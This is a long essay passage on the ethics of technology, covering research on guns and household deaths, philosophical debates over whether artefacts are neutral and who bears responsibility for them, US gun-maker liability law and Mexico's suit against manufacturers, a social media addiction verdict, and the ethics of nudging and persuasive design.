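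### Gun owners and their families

Because laboratory experiments last only an hour or so and people keep guns for decades, David Studdert and colleagues at Stanford followed a large part of California's adult population. *Patterns of handgun divestment among handgun owners in California* describes their method. Nearly all lawful handgun sales and transfers in the state go through licensed dealers, who report them to the authorities. The researchers linked these reports, from 1985 onwards, to death records and to 13 copies of the voter register made between 2004 and 2016. The register includes about 61% of adult residents, and the linked records can't show who had an illegal gun.

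Studdert and colleagues found that handgun owners had a higher suicide rate than other adults. In 2022 they reported that people who lived with a handgun owner but didn't own one themselves died by homicide at more than twice the rate of similar people in homes without handguns. The difference was largest for fatal shootings at home by a spouse or partner, which were about seven times as common. Most of the victims of these shootings were women.

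These comparisons are vulnerable to *confounding*, where something else explains both the gun and the death. People may buy a handgun because they live with danger, or because they are in a relationship or state of mind that already puts someone at risk. Studying the people who live with owners helps a little, since they didn't buy the gun, but they share the owner's home and many of the owner's troubles. The pattern of killings by partners could arise because guns make domestic quarrels deadlier, because violent men are more likely to buy guns, or for both reasons.

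In *Household Firearm Ownership and Firearm Mortality*, Morral, Agniel and colleagues (2024) tracked gun ownership and deaths over time in 16 demographic groups across the United States. Higher ownership in a group came before increases in its firearm suicide rate, but not before changes in its firearm homicide rate. Higher firearm homicide rates came before reductions in ownership. So murders don't generally seem to lead households to arm themselves, which was one natural way to explain away a link between guns and killings. But the findings also don't support the idea that more gun-owning households lead to more murders.

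That can be consistent with the findings from Chicago and Boston, because guns can make assaults much deadlier even if that effect has little to do with how many law-abiding families own one. A gun in a hunter's cupboard counts towards household ownership but will probably never be near a fight. About two-thirds of the Boston shootings arose from gang disputes, among people whose guns may never appear in a household survey.

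Guns may also save lives, but it is hard to find out how often. In 1995 Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz estimated from a telephone survey that Americans used guns to defend themselves about 2.5 million times a year. The federal government's survey of crime victims suggests a figure nearer 100,000. The federal survey may miss people who don't think of themselves as victims. The telephone survey may overcount, because when an event is rare, a small share of mistaken answers can outnumber the true ones. If one respondent in a hundred wrongly reported a defensive gun use, those errors alone would add about two million to the national estimate.

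In 2015, David Hemenway and Sara Solnick used the federal survey to study whether defending oneself with a gun works. About 4% of victims who did so were injured afterwards, the same as among victims who protected themselves in any way, including by running away or calling for help. Those who used guns lost property less often than other victims who resisted. But there were only 127 cases with a gun, and the comparison could understate the benefit of having one, because people may use a gun only when the attack is already serious. Guns plausibly help some victims, but nobody has shown that they prevent more injuries than other kinds of resistance.

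### What each claim has earned

Complete substitution of other weapons for guns is very unlikely, because it would require nearly all killers to have been determined to kill. The single wounds, drinking and quarrels between friends in Zimring's records suggest that many weren't. Some people certainly would kill by other means, but nobody knows how many.

Instrumentality has much better support. Two methods with different weaknesses produce results in the same direction, and the effects are large enough to remain even if the estimates contain a good deal of error. Anyone who uses the slogan to mean that the gun makes no difference to who dies is almost certainly wrong, though this doesn't count against Pitt, who never meant that.

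The evidence that a gun changes a person is weak, at least for sudden changes. Seeing a gun may make some people slightly more aggressive, and holding one may slightly affect how they react to a picture of a shoe. No experiment shows that picking up a gun turns a wish to injure into a wish to kill. Verbeek's more modest claim about perception has a little support, and the Taser trial gives some reason to look at how the other person sees the weapon. The slow changes in habits and character that DeCosse describes are perhaps the most believable, but they are also the hardest to study because people who already have those habits may be more likely to buy a gun.

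## Who is responsible for what a device makes easier?

Pitt suspects that some people deny the neutrality of artefacts to escape responsibility for what they have done. In his chapter in Kroes and Verbeek's collection, he sums up their excuse as "the machine made me do it". He calls this absurd because machines don't make anyone do anything.

Pitt gives the example of a driver who brakes for a child who has run into the street. The brakes fail and the car hits the child. According to Pitt, either the driver neglected to have the brakes inspected and maintained, or the brakes were faulty and whoever installed or inspected them failed to do their job. In both cases, he holds a person rather than the car responsible.

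People occasionally try this excuse. The anthropologist Allan Hanson, in another chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection, quotes a CNN report on the trial of the actor Shelley Malil for attempted murder. Malil repeatedly told the court that the knife did it. The victim, Kendra Beebe, said that Malil, not the knife, had stabbed her 23 times. Hanson thinks virtually everyone would agree with her, including the philosophers who reject neutrality. Pitt doesn't name any philosopher who uses the excuse. He accuses Winner of pushing an ideology about large electric companies, but by Pitt's own account Winner blames the people on their boards of directors.

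Pitt's two possibilities are also not the only ones. The brakes might have had a flaw that no inspection could have revealed, in which case nobody was at fault. Failed brakes are also an easy case, because the machine malfunctioned. Pitt says that the people who design and make a machine are responsible for its "proper function", but a gun that fires when someone pulls the trigger is functioning properly.

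Critics can therefore make the opposite charge, that neutrality excuses makers. If a gun is just a tool and the culprit is whoever used it, a company that made it easy to hide and sold it carelessly seems to have done nothing wrong. The neutrality thesis doesn't imply this, since Pitt can blame a careless gun company just as he blames a careless mechanic. But the slogan draws attention to the user, and Pitt's example covers makers only when their product fails.

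### Causing harm, deserving blame and having to prevent it

People use the word "responsible" for at least three things, and much of the dispute comes from mixing them up.

- *Causal contribution.* Something contributes to a harm if it helps to bring the harm about. Guns, storms and shopkeepers can all do this.
- *Blame.* People deserve blame for a harm if they did wrong in bringing it about. This usually requires that they could have acted otherwise and that they knew, or should have known, what might follow.
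- *A duty to foresee and prevent.* People have this duty if they are in a position to anticipate a harm and take reasonable steps against it. They have it before anything happens, and even if nothing ever does.

Suppose a man buys a pistol in the morning and shoots his neighbour in a quarrel that evening. The man, the pistol, the shop and the factory all helped cause the shooting, and the man deserves blame. The shopkeeper certainly deserves blame too if the man was shouting in the shop about what he would do to his neighbour, but probably doesn't if the man paid quietly and passed every check.

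The manufacturer never met him, but it knows that some buyers will be angry, careless or drunk, and we can ask what it ought to do about that when it designs a trigger or chooses which shops to supply. It could neglect this duty for years without anyone being hurt, like a driver who never has the brakes checked and never needs to stop suddenly.

### Can things share responsibility?

Latour says in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* that the actants share responsibility for an action. This is true if it means that they all help cause the action, but he would need a further argument to show that they share the blame, and he doesn't give one.

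Hanson starts from a principle that he thinks everyone accepts, that responsibility for a deed lies with its doer, and compares two views of who the doer is. According to *methodological individualism*, only human beings do things. According to *composite agency theory*, the doer is whatever combination of people and things the deed required. On this second view, when a blind man walks down the street with a stick, the doer is the man, the stick and the street. When he reads Braille, it is the man and the raised dots. Malil couldn't have stabbed anyone without a knife, so on the composite view he and the knife are responsible together.

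Hanson gives two answers to the obvious objection that nobody punishes the knife. The first is that people have sometimes punished animals and things. After an uprising, the authorities might flog or destroy the bells that had summoned the rebels. When Hanson was a boy, a friend of his brother's broke a leg on the family toboggan, and the friend's father came that evening to chop it up with an axe. The second, more serious answer is that we decide who is responsible before we decide on a punishment, so punishment can't be what makes someone responsible. We mostly reserve punishment for people because a knife wouldn't know it was being punished.

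This is a reasonable answer, but responsibility also seems to require a mind. Hanson replies that having a mind is a way of acting, and that many intelligent acts, such as playing the violin, require an object as well as a person, so the two together can have the mental capacities needed for responsibility. Yet he adds that the combination must include a rational human being. Nobody holds a bird of prey responsible for eating lambs, or a toilet for overflowing. If a combination needs a rational person to be responsible, the simplest explanation is that the person is the responsible part.

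The composite view also makes it hard to say who should answer for a deed afterwards. Hanson says that different deeds have different doers, and that a doer doesn't keep a stable form from one deed to the next. If so, the doer of a stabbing no longer exists once the man puts down the knife, and a court can try only the man, who was one part of that doer.

Hanson's best example is Eurotransplant, an automated system that ranks patients who need an organ, using compatibility, age, waiting time, distance from the donor and the balance among the participating countries. No person decides that a particular patient should come first, so Hanson thinks the whole system is responsible, including its designers, operators, hardware and software. But people chose the criteria and decided to rely on the ranking, and they can answer for both. Similarly, the organisers of a lottery don't choose the winner,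 but they are accountable if the draw is unfair.

Verbeek writes in Kroes and Verbeek's collection that, while he was working on *Moralizing Technology*, people asked him at least once a month whether we should really blame cars for traffic accidents. They feared that wrongdoers would blame their machines, or that everyone would become morally lazy. Verbeek agrees that only people can be blamed, but he replies that recognising a device's influence makes them more responsible, because designers and users who understand that influence can do something about it. He thinks designers have a duty to make an educated guess about how people will use a device.

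Verbeek's ultrasound example supports this reply, because the scanner has given people new responsibilities without relieving them of any old ones. He mentions "wrongful life" cases, in which children have sued their parents or doctors for letting them be born.

### Delegating a task without the responsibility

Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, also in Kroes and Verbeek's collection, explain how we can call artefacts agents while people stay answerable. They distinguish three meanings of "agency":

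- *Causal efficacy* is making a difference to what happens. Artefacts have this, though only in combination with people.
- *Acting for* someone is performing a task on their behalf. A traffic light directs cars in place of a police officer, and a landmine kills on behalf of whoever laid it.
- *Autonomy*, in the moral sense, is the ability to choose and to act for reasons. Johnson and Noorman attribute this only to human beings.

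Their most useful point is that people can delegate a task to a thing but not the responsibility for it. A literary agent who negotiates a contract uses her own judgement, and her client can ask her afterwards why she accepted the terms. But if a clock's hands start going backwards, we call the clock broken, not irresponsible, and if we blame anyone, we blame the people who made it.

Johnson and Noorman consider extending moral agency to a whole system, including the gun, the gunman, the manufacturer, the seller and the policymakers. They fear that responsibility would then be "everywhere and nowhere". They would rather hold people responsible for the artefacts they make, partly because people behave differently when they expect to be held accountable. This is a good reason to give makers duties even when it is hard to say how much blame they deserve. It doesn't show how to divide those duties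 among a designer, a manager and a politician, which Johnson and Noorman admit is still a challenge.

### Responsibility isn't a fixed amount

The maker of a device can be to blame for a death without the user being any less to blame. Many of these worries depend on the contrary idea that there is only so much responsibility to divide between them. If a woman hires a man to kill her husband, both are fully guilty of murder. If two lifeguards fall asleep on duty and a swimmer drowns whom either could have saved, neither can pass half the blame to the other.

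The same is true of the harm that people could have prevented. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people in a city die in shootings in one year. If the shooters had held back, all 100 would have lived. If manufacturers had fitted locks that only the owner could open, the 30 people shot by gun thieves would have lived. If shops had turned away suspicious customers, 20 would have lived. These numbers add up to 150, although only 100 people died, because more than one group could have prevented some of the deaths. The shooters could have prevented all 100 deaths, no matter how many the manufacturers could also have prevented.

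Compensation works differently. If a court awards a family a million dollars, every dollar the manufacturer pays is one the gunman doesn't have to pay. This may be why responsibility seems like something to divide.

A maker's conduct can still make a user less blameworthy if it deprives him of the knowledge or freedom that blame requires. A driver who had the brakes inspected is innocent when they fail, because he couldn't have known that they would. A child may have little control over a habit that a company designed its product to create. Both would be just as innocent if the cause had been natural. A man who deliberately shoots his neighbour usually has both knowledge and freedom, so the shop's carelessness doesn't make him less guilty of murder.

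### The American law on gun makers

Courts have to decide who pays when someone uses a device to cause harm. In 2005, after a series of suits against gun companies over other people's crimes, the U.S. Congress restricted what courts could decide in gun cases by passing the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. The Act bars most civil suits against manufacturers and sellers over the criminal or unlawful misuse of their guns. One of its stated purposes is to stop suits over harm "solely caused" by such misuse when the gun "functioned as designed and intended", which is close to Pitt's idea that makers are responsible for proper function.

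There are six exceptions. The Act still allows:

- suits against someone convicted of supplying a gun for use in certain serious crimes, by people whom the crime directly harmed
- suits against a seller for *negligent entrustment*, which means supplying a gun to someone who the seller knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously, and who then does (suits for *negligence per se*, which means negligence by breaking a safety law, fall under the same exception)
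- suits against a manufacturer or seller that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if this was a *proximate cause* of the harm, meaning a cause close enough to it for legal purposes
- suits for breach of contract or warranty
- suits over injuries that result directly from a defect in the gun's design or manufacture
- proceedings by the Attorney General to enforce federal gun laws

The rule on negligent entrustment requires sellers to foresee harm, as they clearly should when a customer shouts threats in the shop. But the Act defines "seller" as an importer, a dealer or a seller of ammunition, so this exception doesn't cover manufacturers as such.

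The exception for defects doesn't apply if someone fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act, because that act "shall be considered the sole proximate cause" of the harm. For example, a pistol's owner may be able to sue the manufacturer over its design if it goes off when he drops it. But he can't use this exception if a thief shoots him with the same pistol, even if a better lock would have stopped the thief.

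For these cases, Congress treated legal responsibility as a fixed amount and assigned all of it to the criminal. That determines who can be sued over a defect, but not what caused the death or who deserves blame. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Curtis (2026) published a discussion draft that would narrow the exception further by allowing such suits only if the gun was "being lawfully used".

The Act doesn't give gun companies complete immunity. Everytown Law's *PLCAA Manual* (2026), a gun-control group's guide to such litigation, criticises the Act for leading courts to dismiss some deserving cases, but notes that many courts have allowed claims against dealers and manufacturers for their own wrongdoing.

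### Mexico's suit against the manufacturers

In 2021 Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers. The country has one gun store and issues fewer than 50 permits a year, and its government says up to 90% of the guns recovered at crime scenes came from the United States. Mexico relied on the exception for companies that knowingly break gun laws, arguing that the manufacturers had aided and abetted dealers who sold illegally to traffickers.

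Mexico accused the manufacturers of supplying dealers they knew to be corrupt and of failing to stop risky practices such as bulk sales. It also objected to the design of some guns, including military-style rifles, guns with serial numbers that criminals could remove, and a Colt pistol bearing the image of the Mexican revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the Act barred the suit. To aid and abet a crime, someone has to take part in it "as in something that he wishes to bring about". The Court compared two earlier cases:

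- A mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor at least 5,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, when an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. That is about 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy also offered him discounts, pressed him to buy and ignored official warnings. In 1943 the Court upheld its conviction.
- Social media companies knew that supporters of the terrorist group ISIS were using their platforms, but they gave the group no special treatment and "stood back and watched". In 2023 the Court ordered the dismissal of a suit against them by victims of an attack.

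Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the opinion, thought the gun manufacturers were more like the social media companies. She accepted that some dealers sell to traffickers and that the manufacturers know it, but called this "indifference" rather than assistance. The complaints about design didn't change her conclusion, because many ordinary Americans buy military-style rifles legally, law-abiding Hispanic Americans might like the Zapata pistol, and federal law doesn't require serial numbers that can't be removed.

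The decision was about complicity, an especially serious kind of blame. Kagan wrote that what Mexico had plausibly alleged about sales to offenders was "a lesser wrong", and that responsible manufacturers might well restrict how dealers sell their guns. So the decision doesn't show that the manufacturers behaved well, or that they have no moral duty to prevent trafficking.

The U.S. Supreme Court also left open whether the manufacturers were a proximate cause of the violence in Mexico. The case ended before a trial, so no court established what the manufacturers knew about particular dealers. Justice Clarence Thomas noted that the Court hadn't settled what counts as a "violation" of a gun law. He suggested that plaintiffs might first need a separate finding that the company was guilty or liable. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought Mexico's main mistake was failing to identify specific violations.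 A plaintiff who could name the dealer, the sale and the law might therefore do better.

Jackson also explained that Congress passed the Act so that legislators, not courts, would decide which precautions gun companies must take. This explanation doesn't depend on guns being neutral. Someone could agree that legislators should decide and still think they should demand many more precautions.

### Social media and addictive design

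The suit over ISIS was about terrorists' use of social media, but newer suits are about harm to the platforms' own users. A 1996 federal law protects websites from most claims over what their users post, so plaintiffs have a reason to challenge the design instead. They treat a feature such as an endless feed as a product defect, much like a dangerous brake.

The best-known of these suits went to trial in Los Angeles in early 2026. A young woman sued Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and Google, which owns YouTube, saying she had become addicted to social media as a child. According to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. The award was $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

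MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge let the verdict against both companies stand in June. Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported a few days later that YouTube had appealed too. The verdict may still be overturned.

Even if it does, the verdict concerns one woman. Other juries don't have to follow it, and other plaintiffs must still prove that the design harmed them. The verdict also doesn't establish that social media is addictive for most users. The judge didn't have to agree with the jury to leave its verdict in place.

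The jury's finding nevertheless poses a problem for the idea that makers are responsible only for ensuring that their products work properly. The complaint was that the platforms were too effective at what their designers intended, not that anything had broken. But the verdict is consistent with the view that artefacts are morally neutral, because the jury blamed the companies rather than the apps.

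American law treats the two industries differently mainly because a typical suit against a gun company involves a criminal who harmed the victim, and Congress has barred most such suits. In the Los Angeles case, the user was herself the victim, she had started as a child, and no criminal was involved.

The closest parallel with a gun is a suicide, where the user is also the victim. The Act covers criminal or unlawful misuse, and suicide generally isn't a crime in the United States, so a family might argue that the Act doesn't apply. They would still have to persuade a court that the gun was badly designed, even though it fired as its makers intended.

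## When may designers steer people's behaviour?

Makers who can foresee how people will misuse a product have some duty to prevent the harm. Hans Achterhuis's proposal to moralise devices goes further and asks designers to make people behave better. His 1995 article "The Moralisation of Devices" was a response to constant moralising about the environment. In *Technology design as experimental ethics*, Verbeek (2013) summarises the complaint that ordinary life would become impossible if some activists had their way, because people would have to think morally about the power of every lamp, the length of every shower and the way they drive.

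Achterhuis proposed handing some of these tasks to devices. People could fit a shower head that uses less water instead of telling one another to take shorter showers, and a transport company could install turnstiles instead of urging passengers to buy a ticket. He thought the norms behind such devices had wide support, and that people were too weak and limited to carry every moral responsibility by themselves.

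FutureLearn's *How can you design moral technology?* explains the idea as a way for people to keep to principles they accept but sometimes fail to follow. This fits the shower head better than the turnstile. Someone who buys a water-saving shower head because she knows she will linger is holding herself to her own principle, whereas a fare dodger never chose the turnstile. The company can justify the turnstile by pointing to what he owes the other passengers, but that is closer to policing him than to helping him overcome a weak will.

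### Freedom, credit and rule by engineers

Verbeek reports two main objections from Dutch critics. The first is that steering people with devices attacks their freedom and dignity, and that people who don't act freely aren't acting morally. The second is that such steering replaces democracy with *technocracy*, or rule by engineers, because designers would settle moral questions that belong to politics.

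The objection about freedom is that steering people's behaviour limits their choices and denies them moral credit for acting well. The point about credit is correct but matters little in Achterhuis's cases. A drunk man whose car won't start deserves no praise for staying off the road, but the pedestrian he would have killed is still alive. It would be strange to keep drunk driving easy so that sober drivers could earn more credit. Motives matter more in other parts of life. If an app wrote people's thank-you letters, the letters would be worth less, because a thank-you letter is supposed to express the sender's own gratitude.

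A related fear is that people will become morally lazy. Verbeek (2009), in *Ambient Intelligence and Persuasive Technology*, connects this fear with the American philosopher Albert Borgmann's complaint that technology supplies at the touch of a button what people once had to work for. Technology could likewise spare people the work of moral reflection. Schiaffonati (2024), in *Promises and Perils in Moralizing Technologies*, also worries that people who constantly delegate moral decisions may lose the ability to make them. Neither offers evidence that this happens. People who no longer have to think about shower heads might equally have more attention left for harder questions.

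Verbeek answers the complaint about choice by comparing devices with laws. Laws limit our freedom too, and few people think the law against murder insults their dignity. On this view, people have little reason to object to a speed bump in a street where children play.

Schiaffonati tests this comparison with an imaginary alcohol lock, which analyses a driver's breath and keeps the car from starting if the driver is over the legal limit. The lock costs nothing extra, works in a moment, never makes a mistake and keeps the data private. Unlike a law, however, the lock takes away the driver's option of disobeying and accepting the consequences.

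Usually this is an advantage. But suppose a father has had slightly too much wine when his child is badly hurt and no ambulance can come. A court could excuse him for driving to the hospital, but the lock would have stopped him. The comparison with law therefore works better for speed bumps, which drivers can cross at full speed if they have a good enough reason to risk the damage. Schiaffonati suggests that something like an annoying seat-belt alarm might be a better design for the lock.

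On technocracy, Verbeek concedes that laws are made democratically and moralised devices usually aren't. He replies that if nobody openly discusses how products influence people, designers alone will decide, which is itself a kind of technocracy. This is only half right, because a team that never thought about its product's influence affects people without answering to them but doesn't try to govern them, as a team with a plan for how they should live would.

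The two objections can also conflict. Schiaffonati compares the alcohol lock with a smart shower head that learns how its owner likes to shower and saves up to half the water without reducing comfort. She reports that most people say they wouldn't buy the lock but nearly all would buy the shower head. Yet the lock enforces a law that elected representatives passed, while a few designers choose the shower head's goals in private. So the lock does worse on freedom but better on democracy. People may worry less about who chose the values in a device when they don't notice it limiting them.

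### Does inevitable influence justify deliberate influence?

Verbeek's central reply to the critics is that technologies always influence what people do, so "we had better try to give this influence a desirable form". He makes a stronger claim in his 2009 article, where he argues that it is immoral to refuse to deal responsibly with this unavoidable influence, rather than to influence behaviour through technology.

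The argument works best where every option steers people somehow. The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, who made the word *nudge* popular in 2008, give the example of a company canteen. If the fried snacks are within reach and the salads are behind refrigerator doors, many people will eat the snacks. Something has to go at the front, so the manager can't avoid influencing what people eat, and placing the food at random wouldn't be more respectful than thinking about where to put it.

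Most moralised devices, by contrast, can be left out. Nobody has to install an alcohol lock, for example. A car without one will still influence its driver in other ways, but that doesn't make the lock's influence inevitable. Similarly, we can't talk to our friends without affecting their moods, but this doesn't entitle us to plan a conversation so that a friend will feel guilty and lend us money.

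Deliberate influence, unlike the accidental kind, can also grow stronger when people resist it. A wide road tempts drivers to speed, but it doesn't become more tempting when they resist. A designer who wants a particular result can keep improving the device until people give in, as Latour's imaginary engineers did when he evaded their seat belts. People who object to automatic speed limiters may know that roads and engines already influence them and still not want someone to have that much control over their driving.

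Designers cannot avoid influencing what people do, so they have no duty to avoid it. That influence also gives them a reason to look for harmful side effects, which Verbeek calls the minimal option. The more ambitious option, building in behaviour they consider desirable, needs further justification. We have to know what the designers want people to do, how the device gets them to do it, and who agreed to it.

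Verbeek in effect accepts this, because he asks designers to assess four things: the effects they intend and their reasons for them, the unintended effects they could foresee, the method of influence, and the eventual results. Designers may reject a device after answering these questions, but the claim that influence is inevitable gives them no grounds to do so, because it applies equally to good and bad devices.

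As a simpler safeguard, Thaler and Sunstein require that people can always opt out. In their canteen example, the croquettes remain on sale. They call their approach *libertarian paternalism* because it guides people towards what is supposed to be good for them but leaves them free to ignore the guidance. Verbeek objects that they still imagine people standing outside technology and either accepting or rejecting its influence. He would rather people learned how their devices affect them and shaped their lives accordingly, an idea of freedom he takes from Foucault.

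He is right that opting out is often not enough. Someone who never notices where the salads are won't think of ignoring the arrangement. But the opt-out still matters, and Verbeek's own example depends on one. In it, a system monitors patients with a serious lung disease through sensors on the body and advises them how much to exercise. He defends the system partly by pointing out that patients can ignore or modify the advice. If they couldn't, knowing that it influences them would be much less of a comfort.

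### Guessing what a device will do

Designers who want to steer people well have to know what their products will do, which Verbeek thinks is harder than answering the moral objections. He recommends a *mediation analysis*, an informed guess about how a product will shape what its users do and experience. The simplest way is to imagine the product in use.

His example is Eternally Yours, a collective of Dutch industrial designers who wanted to reduce waste. They thought the main problem was that people throw most products away long before they wear out. People may discard a product because it breaks beyond repair, a newer model makes it outdated, or they no longer like it. Eternally Yours concentrated on the last reason and looked for ways to make people fond of their things.

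Sigrid Smits designed a couch with a pattern stitched into the velour. The pattern is invisible at first and gradually appears as people sit on the couch, so wear makes the couch more interesting. Sven Adolph designed an electric heater surrounded by ceramic shells of different heights, each with a vertical opening. Its owners arrange the shells to direct the warmth. They have to put the heater in the room and sit around it, as they would with a campfire, because they can't hide it under a windowsill like an ordinary radiator.

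Verbeek gives no evidence that owners kept these things for longer, though someone could easily grow attached to them. A family that finds the heater a nuisance may put it in the attic and buy a radiator, and the design would then have increased waste.

To make such guesses more systematic, Verbeek later offered designers a checklist. They should ask whether a device works on people physically, by giving them information, or through their surroundings. They should also ask whether it forces, persuades, seduces or decides for them, and whether it affects individuals' experiences, individuals' actions, shared ways of interpreting things, or social practices. That makes 48 combinations. Using the checklist for the lung patients suggests that constant monitoring could lead them to see their whole lives in medical terms, and that they might get the blame when something goes wrong. Designers could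 respond by limiting patients to two checks a day and requiring regular visits to a nurse or doctor.

Verbeek's other method is to widen *constructive technology assessment*, a procedure that brings users, companies and pressure groups together while a technology is in development. Its supporters compare the development of technology to evolution, with the market and government regulation selecting among designers' variations. Unlike nature, designers can find out in advance what will survive, so they hold meetings, look for agreement and change the design in response.

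This could also make moralised technology more democratic, because designers would no longer decide alone. But Verbeek thinks the procedure pays too much attention to the people involved and too little to what the artefact will do once people use it. He would add that to the agenda of the meetings, so that participants discuss how living with the heater might change their evenings as well as whether they like it.

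Verbeek admits that neither method can predict use completely, because people find new uses for devices and even the intended uses have unplanned effects. He mentions speed bumps that attract skateboarders, whose presence doesn't necessarily make the road safer. Schiaffonati points out that her smart shower head might save water but waste energy, because training its algorithm could take a lot of electricity.

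Even with more imagination or larger meetings, designers would still lack much of the information, because it comes only from use. People at a meeting can say how they expect to behave with a device they have never owned, but they may be wrong. Schiaffonati cites David Collingridge's dilemma from 1980. When a technology is new, we can still change it but don't know its effects, and by the time we know them, it may be too well established to change. This is a good reason to start with small trials and to prefer devices that people can easily remove.

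Making design decisions democratically in meetings also has limits. A company chooses whom to invite, the participants may not agree, and nobody elected them. Such a meeting can improve a shower head, but it would be a poor substitute for a parliament in deciding whether to put an alcohol lock in every car.

### Persuasive technology

Much of the later debate has been about computers. In the late 1990s the American psychologist B. J. Fogg named the study of computers as persuasive technologies "captology". *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) introduced the subject from five perspectives, including ethics. In *Technology, wellbeing, and freedom*, Dorrestijn and Verbeek (2013) see nudging and persuasive technology as continuing an older tradition of utopian design, with more modest aims and a better understanding of how things influence people.

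Verbeek describes several such devices. The HygieneGuard reminds children to wash their hands after using the toilet. An EconoMeter shows drivers how much fuel they are using. People trying to lose weight can photograph their meals with a FoodPhone and receive a calorie count. A doll called Baby Think It Over needs attention day and night, to give teenagers a realistic idea of looking after a baby.

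According to *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*, Fogg defined a persuasive technology as an "interactive computing system designed to change people's attitudes or behaviors" without coercion or deception. On this definition, an app that tricks its users isn't a persuasive technology, however well it works. A later definition by Kampik and colleagues includes systems that affect behaviour "in or against the interests" of their users. This is probably better for moral purposes, because it lets us judge a persuasive technology to be dishonest or coercive without having to conclude that it isn't one.

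Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander drew up an early set of ethical rules for designers in 1999, which inspired Verbeek's four-part assessment. They judged persuasion by its motives, methods and outcomes, and held that designers can't pass their responsibility to the machine. Their rules include the following:

- Don't use technology to persuade people of anything that it would be wrong to persuade them of in person.
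- Accept responsibility for every result that you could reasonably have predicted.
- Respect users' privacy as much as your own, and take special care with devices that pass information to others.
- Tell users what you are trying to achieve and how, unless this would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal.
- Never give users false information.
- Don't try to talk users into anything that you wouldn't let someone talk you into.

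The last of these is a golden rule for designers. It rules out hypocrisy, such as making a gambling app and keeping it away from one's own family, but not fanaticism. A designer who never drinks would happily let someone persuade her not to drink, so she could follow the rule while pestering everyone who enjoys a glass of wine.

The exception to the rule about openness is also a problem, because it lets designers with good intentions hide a method when telling users about it would undermine the goal. This covers methods that work only if people don't know about them, which are the ones users have most reason to want to know about.

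Smids argues in *The voluntariness of persuasive technology* that the most important question is whether people change their behaviour voluntarily. A technology fails this test if it coerces people by direct force or a credible threat, or manipulates them through influences they aren't aware of and can't control. To assess a device, Smids proposes asking whether something outside the user controls what the user does, and whether the user acts intentionally. The test has no exception for good causes, so it rules out some of the hidden persuasion that Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander allow.

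Nickel and Spahn, in *Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology*, treat persuasion as a kind of communication. They judge it by *discourse ethics*, a theory associated with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, according to which people should settle questions about values by exchanging reasons as equals. Communication is *symmetrical* if each side can evaluate and answer the other's reasons, and *asymmetrical* if only one side can speak. A road sign is asymmetrical but harmless, because it only gives information. One-way communication becomes a problem when somebody uses it to change what people do, because that means trying to get around their judgement.

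Persuasion falls between the two. Nickel and Spahn think designers have to look for an effective method and make sure the device serves a value its users accept, or would accept on reflection. They call this second condition the *sincerity requirement*. Users can't reply to most devices, so designers have to guess in advance what users value and how they would weigh it against other things. Nickel and Spahn prefer devices that adapt to what users say they care about.

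*Are persuasive technologies really able to communicate?* argues that most persuasive technologies don't offer reasons or arguments, so discourse ethics applies to only a few of them. A seat-belt alarm, for example, gives no argument, but the driver already knows the reason for wearing a belt, and the alarm may simply be a reminder of it. Discourse ethics can still be useful for such devices if we ask whether their designers could openly defend them to the people who use them.

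The proposal to make devices adaptive has a risk that Nickel and Spahn don't discuss. A device that learns what its users value can also learn their weaknesses. Sætra and Mills (2022), in *Psychological interference, liberty and technology*, take up the complaint that liberal political theory overlooks the power of nudges tailored to each person with large amounts of data. *Behavior change beyond intervention* notes that AI is rapidly advancing persuasive technology, including through social bots. Users can at least reply to a program that holds a conversation, but the exchange still isn't symmetrical if nothing they say could change the behaviour the program steers them towards.

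### From persuasion to force

Philosophers writing about medicine often divide influence into three kinds. According to *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, persuasion gives people reasons, coercion deprives them of choice entirely, and manipulation is everything in between. Manipulation then includes both the placement of a canteen's salad counter and a confidence trick. *Digital Well-Being and Online Manipulation* also argues that people use the idea of manipulation too coarsely. According to *Introduction and overview of chapters*, which opens a collection on the subject, scholars have only begun to explore how manipulation differs from nudging and persuasion.

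*Computational persuasion technologies, explainability, and ethical-legal implications* proposes that persuasion leaves people all the alternatives they had before. This separates persuasion from force but not from manipulation, because a shopper who buys too much under the influence of a pleasant smell could also have walked out. *Toward a Philosophy and Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, a master's thesis from Utrecht, has a better criterion. It argues that influence counts as persuasion if it leaves people able to think about the arguments, even if they respond instead to things like an attractive speaker. Psychologists call these the central and peripheral routes to persuasion.

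If we arrange the kinds of influence by how much they leave to a person's own judgement, we get roughly this scale:

- *Persuasion.* A fuel meter shows a driver that hard acceleration is expensive. The driver knows what the meter is for and can ignore it.
- *Nudging.* A canteen puts the salads in front. People can easily take the croquettes instead, though many won't notice the arrangement.
- *Manipulation.* A shop uses smells and colours to make customers buy much more than they intended. They could leave, but they don't know that there is anything to resist.
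- *Force.* An alcohol lock prevents a drunk driver from starting the car. No choice is left.

The order doesn't show which kinds of influence are worse. Most people would accept an alcohol lock more readily than a shop that secretly influenced their emotions, although the lock leaves them less choice. The design researcher Nynke Tromp, whose work Verbeek uses, therefore separates how strong an influence is from how visible it is. The lock's influence is strong but visible, so people can complain about it, vote against it or sue the manufacturer. FutureLearn considers influence that is both strong and hidden the most debatable kind, giving the example of a building without a lift, which makes people take the stairs. This example is rather odd, since anyone with a heavy suitcase will notice that there is no lift, and someone in a wheelchair can't reach the upper floors.

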